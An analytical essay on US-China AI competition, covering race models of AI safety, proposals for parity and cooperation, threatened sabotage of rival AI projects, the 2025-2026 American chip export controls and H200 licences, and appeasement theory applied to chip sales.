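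Babic and Wong argue that AI is unlike a race because one country's use of a model does not use it up. That is true of a downloaded model but not of military superiority, which only one rival can have. Graylin partly concedes this, comparing the commercial contest to a repeated stag hunt and the security contest to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, also describes military AI as a prisoner's dilemma. Graylin wants both countries to focus on spreading useful AI for now and to take on superintelligence together once they understand its risks better.

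### Why parity alone can make a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled how competition affects safety when several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Precautions slow a team down, so its progress equals its capability minus *s*, and the team with the most progress wins.

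A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins safely, it scores 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore prefers to overtake when

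*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/*e* without giving the follower a reason to cut corners and overtake it. If Δ/*e* is 1 or more, the leader takes full precautions. Lower safety levels can also be stable, but both teams score more at this maximum, which the table gives.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
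| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In the model, exact parity gives the worst result, because if one team takes any precautions, the other can win by taking slightly fewer. Halving enmity doubles the leader's safety level, up to a maximum of 1, just as doubling the lead does. At exact parity, however, reducing enmity helps only if it falls to zero, so advocates of parity cannot rely on friendlier relations alone. Some AI risk advocates make a related argument for an American lead, that a country well ahead of its rival has room to be careful.

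The paper also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. This is an argument against more openness between the two countries, but the model leaves out inspections, so it does not show what would happen if each team could also check the other's precautions.

Advocates of parity can reply that real competition is repeated and allows agreements. Graylin points out that governments can watch each other and build reputations over many rounds, and he recommends tit for tat, starting with cooperation. In the model, two equally capable teams with an enmity of 0.5 take no precautions without an agreement, so disaster is certain and both score 0. If both promise full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and scores 0.75 on average (1 for winning or 0.5 for losing). If one team leads by 0.2, the same promise raises the leader's score from 0.4 to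 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. Equal teams therefore gain more in total from an agreement, but they also face greater danger without one.

One of the equal teams could break the promise by cutting its precautions very slightly, and it would then win for certain and score almost 1 instead of 0.75. An agreement would need a way to detect this or punish it later. Punishment has the same limit here as in Rudd's managed competition, because a decisive winner could escape it. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such agreements altogether. They start from the point that AI could greatly increase a state's power, a prospect that also makes cheating tempting.

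### What parity would ask of each government

To accept rough parity, Washington would have to abandon the goal in the title of the Trump administration's 2025 AI action plan, *Winning the AI Race*. Graylin would limit export controls to genuine military uses and weapons of mass destruction, and would regulate American laboratories for safety. He rejects the usual objection that rules at home would let China pull ahead, arguing that China already regulates AI heavily and that its government has reviewed more than 700 models before release. The Carnegie Endowment agrees that mandatory registration and testing have not dramatically slowed Chinese innovation. But China's early rules were mainly meant to control information online, so they do not show that strict testing for catastrophic risks would slow innovation as little.

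Compute poses a harder problem for Washington. American companies control about seven times as much of it as Chinese ones, and Beijing might not regard that as parity even if the two countries' current models were equally good. If automated research began to widen the gap, Washington would have to slow down, share the gains or reassure China enough that it did not feel threatened. None of the main advocates has explained how an American president would persuade voters, companies and the military to accept that.

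Beijing would have to live with the American compute advantage for years without treating it as preparation for an attack. It would also have to give up any plan for a sudden breakthrough and let outsiders see enough of its work to believe it had done so. Chinese laboratories compete fiercely with one another, and the government did not foresee DeepSeek's success, so it would need to know more about them before it could make such a promise credibly.

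Graylin has proposed some narrower measures that would require something from both governments:

- They would keep hotlines staffed, so that neither mistook a terrorist's cyberattack for an attack by the other.
- They would warn each other about security holes in banks and power grids.
- Manufacturers in both countries would program the machines that make DNA and proteins to refuse dangerous sequences. He says nearly all of these machines come from the United States or China.
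- They would pool their efforts in an international laboratory like CERN, the European physics centre. It would build one advanced model, which companies could then adapt for their own customers.

The hotlines and the limits on synthesis machines would require little sacrifice and would be useful even if one country were far ahead. Warnings about security holes would require more, because intelligence agencies in both countries use such holes to spy. The shared laboratory would end much of the race if it worked, but the two governments would have to agree on who controlled the model and trust each other not to build a better one in secret. In *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, MacCarthy suggests starting much smaller, with the two governments exchanging information about AI risks and ways to test for them without expecting an agreement.

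Nobody has defined how large a gap in AI capabilities still counts as rough parity. One possible limit is the point at which a lead threatens nuclear deterrence, the danger described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026). That point would depend partly on the weapons themselves, because submarines that are harder to find can survive against an adversary with better AI. Washington might therefore make parity more stable by not objecting when China makes its nuclear forces harder to destroy, but the Pentagon has usually treated such improvements as a threat.

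### Parity compared with threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes mutual assured AI malfunction as another way to prevent a decisive strategic advantage. Each country would deter the other from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival project that looked like such a bid. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on the computers training the model and escalate, if necessary, to bombing the data centre.

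Both approaches try to prevent either country from dominating the other, but threatened sabotage allows one country to be well ahead, as long as it stops short of the point at which its rival would attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to keep competing hard. The approach relies on fear of attack rather than goodwill. Its weakness is that a government could easily attack too early or too late, because AI improves gradually and the same data centre can train a commercial chatbot or a system for designing weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, discusses whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

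Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats the sabotage proposal as an example of hype about military AI. That follows from her view that nuclear deterrence will hold. If a rival's superintelligence could not disarm the United States, Washington would have little reason to risk a war by bombing a data centre.

The threat of sabotage could in theory provide the enforcement that parity lacks. Each government would promise restraint but keep the ability to wreck the other's project if it cheated. To prepare, however, each would have to break into the other's data centres and power systems in peacetime. The other side could mistake this safeguard for preparation for war, as it could with the intrusions that complicate Rudd's red line on cyberattacks.

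## 2025–2026: American chip controls loosened, then tightened

Between July 2025 and November 2026 the Trump administration loosened chip controls, though by much less than Graylin wants. It agreed to license better chips than Chinese companies had been able to buy since 2022, in return for a share of the revenue. Few of those chips had reached mainland China by November 2026. That month, Washington restricted renting American chips in other countries' data centres.

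### Controls up to January 2025

The controls of October 2022 required a licence to sell China any chip that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips, and BIS refused nearly all applications. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower links but about the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS dropped link speed as a criterion, which brought both chips under the controls. BIS (2023) said it aimed to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military.

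The rules measure a chip's processing power as total processing performance (TPP). This is roughly the number of trillions of calculations the chip does per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 1,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. The October 2023 rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some weaker ones. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the limits.

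In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to the whole world. The rule would have given eighteen close allies nearly free access to American chips, set quotas for most other countries, and kept China shut out. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

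### The H20 ban and the 15% payment

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips it could no longer deliver. In July the administration promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a trade deal in which China resumed exports of rare earth magnets.

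In August the White House confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees for licence applications.

The payment turned out to matter little because Nvidia sold few H20s. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied, and discouraged Chinese firms from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter before the ban took full effect.

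### What the January 2026 rule allowed

In December 2025, a few weeks after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25 percent. BIS published the terms on 15 January 2026. It had previously applied a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless there was a strong reason to approve them. According to the Federal Register (2026), it would now judge them case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

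The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The manufacturers' specifications give approximately these figures:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | BIS policy for China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia Blackwell B200 | 36,000 to 40,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

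The limits sit just above the MI325X, so BIS seems to have drawn them around two existing products.

Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its memory, and it matters most for inference. The chip has to read through the model's weights each time the model produces a word or part of a word. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read them at most 50 times a second, an H200 60 times and a B200 100 times. The H200 is only a fifth faster than the H20 at reading memory, but it has nearly seven times the processing power, which matters more for training. The December decision therefore helped China much more with training models than with running them.

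An exporter had to meet several conditions before BIS would consider an application case by case:

- American customers' orders could not be delayed, and production for China could not use factory capacity needed for American buyers.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory had to test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
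- The buyer had to screen its own customers, so that a barred organisation could not use the chips remotely.
- The exporter had to list remote users with ties to China or six other countries, including Russia and Iran.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring the chips to America before sending them to China. The government charged its 25 percent as an import tariff, which also avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

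Chinese companies commented on the terms before they bought anything. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a congressional committee that in early 2026 the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter explained the companies' position to American officials on a call. It is unclear whether the department changed anything as a result.

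### Requests, approvals and deliveries

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that the government normally keeps secret. They cover applications for the H200 and MI325X up to 11 May 2026. Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell more than 3.44 million chips, and that BIS had approved about a quarter of them, 879,868 chips in 21 applications.

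The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). All four companies are on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. The records mark the orders as "not shipped" (Mathur, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026).

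Approvals did not quickly lead to deliveries. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that Nvidia had delivered none. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The delay seems to have had little to do with reluctance at the top of BIS. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

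The next table sets out the figures by stage. They come from sources of very different quality.

| Stage | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requested from BIS by 11 May 2026 | More than 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs | Government records |
| Approved by BIS by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 | Government records |
| Purchases Beijing might allow, July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | Press report |
| Waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 H200s | Two anonymous sources |
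| Received by major internet companies, November 2026 | About 10,000 H200s each for "several" companies | One anonymous source |
| Nvidia's licensed sales to China, quarter to 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | Company accounts |

According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the sales figure covers all licensed chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200. If all of them had been H200s sold at $25,000 each, a plausible price, Nvidia would have sold 96,000 chips, so it cannot have recorded most of the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong as sales that quarter. Those chips may have belonged to Nvidia or to intermediaries, or the anonymous sources may have overstated the number.

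The stockpile is also large compared with the approvals. AMD's licences for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company DiDi accounted for about 225,000 of the chips that BIS had approved by May, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. BIS approved more buyers after May, so a stockpile of 600,000 is possible, but within about four months Nvidia would have had to ship nearly everything it was then allowed to sell.

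American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes. A chip stored there has therefore left American control, even if companies in Beijing or Shenzhen cannot import it.

### Beijing's brake

The Chinese government decides which chips enter the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report by The Information that in July officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August Beijing was approving the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent case by case, but required most of each company's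 American-approved allowance to stay outside the mainland.

Beijing had a reason to treat training and inference differently. Training the best models requires the strongest chips, which Chinese factories struggle to supply, but weaker chips can handle much inference. Reserving inference for domestic chips gives Huawei and its Chinese competitors a large, steady market and the income and experience they need to improve. Meanwhile, a small supply of H200s keeps Chinese model developers from falling further behind.

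Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government allowed. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker Nvidia cards that comply with the export rules, at a list price of over $35 billion. The orders don't show how many cards Beijing will let in.

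On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that China had already largely refused to take delivery. Weak sales are therefore a likely reason for the halt.

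But Nvidia was also in political trouble at home. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned five days earlier in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that American officials were investigating for possible chip smuggling. The United States had issued new restrictions the day before Kress spoke.

### The rule on overseas data centres

The October 2023 rule barred the export of advanced chips to a third country if they were for a company headquartered in China, but it did not make clear whether it also covered renting out the chips' computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there rented computing power to Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the chips.

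On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to stop this, which took effect three days later. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know the centre provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries. That is roughly 750 H200s or 300 Blackwell chips, far fewer than developers use to train a leading model.

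The limit also applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A Chinese company could not avoid the limit by spreading one training run over four sites with 300 H200s each, because together they would provide about 19 million TPP. The rule also covers chips already installed. A data centre that starts renting them to a large Chinese customer must get authorisation, and centres that already had such customers had 90 days to apply.

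Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Another requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions between approved organisations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington had loosened controls on the Emirates only in July. The rule also formally repealed the diffusion rule.

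BIS took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of disagreement between agencies. It also points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules, and had supported a bill that would give it authority over such services. BIS now says the October 2023 rule already covered them. A company challenging the new rule in court could cite the earlier advice.

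This rule probably affects China's access to compute more than the H200 licences did. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in its last reported quarter, a rate of less than $10 billion a year. The comparison is rough because some of the threatened revenue comes from chips that serve customers outside China. Kress told investors that Nvidia had enough unmet demand elsewhere to avoid any loss.

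By 26 November Nvidia had suspended some sales to data-centre operators in the four Southeast Asian countries while it waited to learn how to obtain licences, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026). Nvidia's board had reinstated Huang three days earlier, after Trump intervened. On 30 November the company said it would apply the new limit worldwide and require foreign companies that rent out its chips to use software that tracks their location. It also supported writing the rule into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*. It is unclear whether H200 shipments to China resumed after Huang's return.

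### The case for keeping China dependent

Huang's main argument for selling chips to China is that withholding them helps Huawei. Developers write software for Nvidia's chips using its programming tools, CUDA, and rewriting it for another chip takes time and money. If Chinese developers stay with Nvidia, Huawei has fewer customers and American companies earn revenue that pays for better chips. Washington could also still cut off the supply in a crisis. In April 2026 Huang called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

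Nvidia has a financial interest in this argument, but officials have made it too. In July 2025 Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. When BIS issued the January 2026 rule, Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem".

The argument depends on whether American chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. Suppose Chinese companies would buy 500,000 chips from Huawei this year if Nvidia sold them none. If Nvidia sells them 200,000 and they buy 200,000 fewer from Huawei, Huawei loses two fifths of its sales. But if Huawei can make only 500,000 chips and its customers want a million, they will buy all of Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's 200,000, so Huawei loses no sales and China has more compute.

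The unofficial prices suggest that demand for AI chips in China exceeds supply, which is closer to the second case. The first case becomes more likely as Huawei expands its production.

Amodei argued in January 2026 that chip sales would boost China's own chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Beijing's division between training and inference is one way this could happen, since Chinese developers could use Nvidia chips to build better models and then run them on Chinese chips.

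The January 2026 rule was also badly designed for creating dependence. To keep Chinese developers on Nvidia for years, Washington would have to let the company sell them many chips, then newer ones as the old ones aged. BIS limited sales to half the American total, and the rule covered only chips already on sale in the United States when it was issued. As Huawei's chips improved, the H200 would have become less attractive every year. The limits make more sense as a way to protect the American lead, and BIS cited the need to maintain "technological superiority".

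### The case for lowering tension

A restrainer would instead defend chip sales by arguing that Beijing sees export controls as a sign that Washington means to keep China behind, and that relaxing them would remove one reason for the two countries to treat each other as enemies. Triolo suggested lighter controls on inference hardware as a way to build confidence, so for him the sale would be useful even if it did nothing for Nvidia.

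Some of the administration's decisions fit this reasoning. The promise of H20 licences was part of a trade truce, and the H200 decision followed Trump's meeting with Xi. In June 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had held off on adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to its trade blacklist to avoid escalating tension with Beijing.

Other decisions do not fit it well. A government trying to reassure a rival would not normally charge it 25 percent for the concession. Washington also released the data-centre rule three days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, and China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures.

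The commercial argument explains the record better than diplomacy does. Officials used it in public, the payments fit it, and Huang lobbied for the H200 decision for months. Diplomacy seems to have influenced when Washington loosened the controls, but mainly because chips could be traded for magnets. That kind of bargaining differs from restraint, because a government trying to stay as far ahead as possible could make the same trade. Neither reason explains the November rule, which came from officials who wanted to limit China's compute and were helped by a scandal.

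### What so few deliveries can test

The episode provides little evidence about the effects of selling advanced chips to China. If several companies received 10,000 H200s each, and "several" means five, the mainland received 50,000 through this route, or less than 6 percent of what BIS had approved by May. Three people told Reuters that small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries. Even with those, the chips were too few and too recent to make Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, or for anyone to measure how much they improved Chinese models. Calmer relations can't be attributed to the chips either, because the two governments were negotiating over tariffs and magnets at the same time.

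The episode tests one assumption behind the dependence argument, that China would buy American chips if Washington allowed it. Chinese companies tried to buy them, but their government let in a limited number and kept most inference for domestic suppliers. This is fairly strong evidence that Beijing will not accept broad dependence on these terms, although it may have been holding out for Blackwell chips. The 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards could be a better test, because companies would probably use them for inference, the market Beijing wants to protect.

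Washington's record gave Beijing a reason to be careful about relying on American chips. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with export rules, and three months later it allowed them again. In November 2026, Chinese companies that rented chips in Malaysia learned that their suppliers needed a licence to keep serving them. The leverage that Huang says Washington would have is the power to cut China off, and each use of that power gives Chinese buyers another reason not to depend on American chips.

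## 2025–2026: is selling chips to China appeasement?

Opponents of the H200 licences say Washington is rewarding Chinese pressure. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in strong magnets for electric motors and guided missiles. In April 2025, after Trump sharply raised tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences for exports of several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets. In July the Trump administration promised H20 licences as part of the deal that restored the magnet supply.

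In *Rational Appeasement*, Treisman (2004) defines appeasement as making unilateral concessions to a challenger in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. By that definition the July deal was a trade, not appeasement, because Washington got magnets in return. But China had sold those magnets without special licences until April, so Washington made a concession to regain access it had before. Beijing could answer that it had imposed the licences only in retaliation for tariffs.

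### The case against concessions

Pottinger and Gallagher made the general objection while Biden was president. In their 2024 essay, they accused him of putting a "short-term thaw" with China's leaders ahead of long-term victory. They pointed out that China had more than doubled its nuclear arsenal since 2020 and was supporting Russia, Iran and North Korea. After the columnist Fareed Zakaria called a hawkish strategy a mistake, they complained in a letter to The Washington Post, *The high cost of failing to contain China* (2024), that he had considered the risks of countering China but not the consequences of failing to act.

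Pottinger and Gallagher objected mainly to diplomacy for its own sake, and they gave Biden credit for restricting Chinese access to critical technology. Their argument applies more strongly to a president who both holds summits and loosens those restrictions.

Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, applies the appeasement objection to chip sales. He thinks Beijing's rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into a "tech détente" that may sacrifice long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. If China gets chip licences by cutting off minerals, it has a reason to do it again. The chips would also make China stronger when it makes its next demand.

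Bresnick describes a Chinese strategy with two tracks. Beijing has told data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. Meanwhile, Chinese companies use the best American chips they can get, because domestic ones are scarce. Huawei would reportedly make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, which together would provide less than 1 percent of the computing capacity that its American competitors produce. On this account, American chips help China through years when it would otherwise fall behind.

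Some of the benefit reaches the Chinese military. Researchers at Georgetown University studied thousands of its procurement documents and found requests for AI to run drone swarms, speed up decisions and possibly track American submarines. The documents also mention DeepSeek, which trains its models on American hardware. Bresnick admits that many military uses, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips, and that smugglers get around export controls. He sees the controls as a way to delay China and give the Pentagon time.

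In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel objects to the near-equality that concessions might produce. He expects China to refuse serious cooperation on issues such as autonomous weapons and genetic engineering, so he thinks two nearly equal powers would push each other towards lower standards. He therefore wants the United States to seek decisive technical superiority. His conclusion depends on his pessimism about cooperation, and he does not address how Beijing might react if the United States sought that superiority.

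### When a concession makes sense

*Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a state that is losing ground to a rival whose aims it does not know, as Britain was in the 1930s. The declining state does better to satisfy the rival than to fight if the rival's aims are limited, but if they are unlimited, it does better to fight early, while it is still strong. The earlier it stands firm, however, the more likely it is to fight a war it could have avoided. In Powell's model, the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

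Whether a state should concede to a rival's threat depends on how much the rival wants. Suppose a state holds assets worth 100, and a rival threatens war unless it gets assets worth 10. If the state fights now, it has a 70 percent chance of keeping everything and otherwise loses everything. The war costs it 20 either way, so fighting is worth 50 on average. If the state concedes and the rival wanted only the 10, the state keeps 90. If the rival wants everything, it comes back next year, and the state has to fight then for the whole 100.

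| Chance of winning next year, after the concession | Value of fighting next year | Conceding is better if the chance of unlimited aims is |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | anything short of certainty |
| 60% | 40 | below 80% |
| 40% | 20 | below 57% |
| 20% | 0 | below 44% |

In the first row, the concession does not change the balance of power, so the state loses nothing by testing its rival. In the last row, the state has to be fairly confident that its rival's aims are limited.

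Refusing also makes sense more often when a conflict would do less harm. Beijing has answered American chip policy by threatening to restrict mineral supplies, which would do much less harm than a war. If the loss from conflict in the example were 5 instead of 20, the threshold in the third row would fall from 57 to 45 percent.

Treisman adds a second reason to concede, for a state with several challengers and limited resources. Suppose two challengers in turn each owe a great power something worth 15, and forcing payment costs 10. If it fights the first, it gains 5 but is so weakened that a second fight would recover only 7.5, less than the cost. The second challenger knows this and refuses to pay. If the great power lets the first challenger off, it stays strong enough to make its threat against the second believable, and collects 15. This works as long as the second challenger thinks there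 is at least a 60 percent chance that the great power is strong.

Treisman suggests that selective appeasement slowed the decline of the British Empire, while Habsburg Spain hastened its own decline by fighting for its reputation. He also argues that when a state concedes where fighting would do it great harm, others learn little about what it will do where fighting would do it little harm. By that reasoning, a chip licence granted under pressure over minerals need not convince anyone that Washington would give way elsewhere.

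Some conservatives defend Trump's policy as a "tactical détente" that buys time to strengthen the military and end American dependence on Chinese supplies, according to Medeiros in *A New and Dangerous Era for US-China Ties*. *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time* describes British appeasement in the 1930s as a similar strategy of avoiding war "at least in the short term".

Time helps Washington only if it reduces its dependence on Chinese minerals faster than China reduces its dependence on American chips. Medeiros, who worked on Asia in the Obama White House, reports that the administration expects to close the gap in its mineral supply in one to two years, but that most experts think it will take at least five. If the experts are right, China could win several more concessions before it can no longer use minerals as a threat.

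Treisman's argument also has a limit, since giving way is never rational when a challenger seeks to destroy its adversary in a single round. Someone who believes that China wants a decisive strategic advantage, and that a shipment of chips could provide it, therefore cannot use his theory to justify the sale.

### Why chips are the hard case

In the example, much depended on how far the concession weakened the state that made it. Fearon (1996) studied this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory, and the share each holds this year determines its odds of winning a war next year. The state that gains territory cannot commit in advance to stop demanding more once it has grown stronger.

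Suppose each state starts with half the territory, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share. The whole territory yields 1 a year, and each year counts 90 percent as much as the one before, so owning all of it forever is worth 10. A war costs 1. A state that fights now can expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

Now its rival demands one percent of the territory. If the state agrees, it gets 0.49 this year and can still fight next year with a 49 percent chance of winning. That fight is worth 4.9 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 in today's terms. The total is again 4, so the state gains nothing by fighting and gives in. The calculation gives the same result every year, so after fifty years the state has nothing left.

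The result depends on how much territory improves military odds. If each extra slice improves the odds only half as much, the slices shrink and the process settles near a 70–30 split. If each slice improves the odds twice as much, the slices grow as the rival gets stronger. A concession that causes a sudden jump in power, such as land beyond a mountain range, can lead to war, because the weaker state may prefer to fight before its rival crosses the mountains.

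Advanced chips resemble Fearon's territory because China can use them to build models that increase its future bargaining power. Supporters of the dominance doctrine disagree with Lonergan and Jensen about how much bargaining power AI provides. If AI leads compound, chip sales resemble the growing slices, or even the sudden jump. If nuclear deterrence holds whatever happens in AI, the two countries would still reach a stable balance even if China gained from the chips.

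Chips also differ from land, which stays valuable for centuries. An H200 will be out of date within a few years, so its effect on China's power will fade unless China has used it to build something lasting.

The other proposals for living with China shift power by different amounts.

| Concession | Effect on China's future power | What Washington could take back |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Large if they speed up model development, and part of the gain reaches the military | Future sales, but not chips already delivered |
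| An incident hotline | Almost none | The whole arrangement, at once |
| Methods for testing AI safety | Small, unless the methods also improve the models | Future exchanges, but not knowledge already shared |
| A public statement that Washington does not seek to cripple China's economy | None directly | The statement, at some cost to its credibility |
| Leaving some countries to the Chinese AI stack | Possibly large, but slow | Little, once those countries have built on Chinese systems |

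The hotline belongs in the top row of the first example, so Washington does not need to know Beijing's aims before agreeing to one. Chips belong further down, though how far is uncertain. Glaser designed his Taiwan bargain so that Beijing's concessions would reveal its aims, but the H200 licences did not require anything from Beijing that would show whether its ambitions are limited.

### The security dilemma

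Advocates of restraint answer that refusing to concede is also dangerous. In what international relations scholars call a "security dilemma," one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, so both arm and neither gains. Washington may deny China chips to keep its own lead, but Chinese leaders can reasonably see this as an attempt to hold their country down. On this view, Pottinger and Gallagher mistake some of China's reactions for proof of its ambitions.

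*House China hawk lights a match on his way out the door*, published in Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours restraint, attacked Pottinger and Gallagher's call to suspend dialogue, declare a new cold war and establish primacy in Asia. Their essay also drew criticism from people who support a tough line on China. *What Does America Want From China* collected replies from Rush Doshi, Weiss and others, one of which warned that confrontation without limits "risks runaway escalation". *Pottinger and Gallagher Reply* acknowledged that their view of the threat had much in common with that of Doshi, who had worked on China policy in the Biden White House. So someone can oppose confrontation without limits and still oppose selling chips to China.

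Denying China chips may also look like a bid for dominance. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal by Hendrycks and his co-authors that rivals should respond to any such bid with preventive sabotage. If governments did this, chip controls meant to keep "as large of a lead as possible" could help provoke an attack. But so far, Beijing's open retaliation for the controls has been economic, mainly restrictions on mineral exports.

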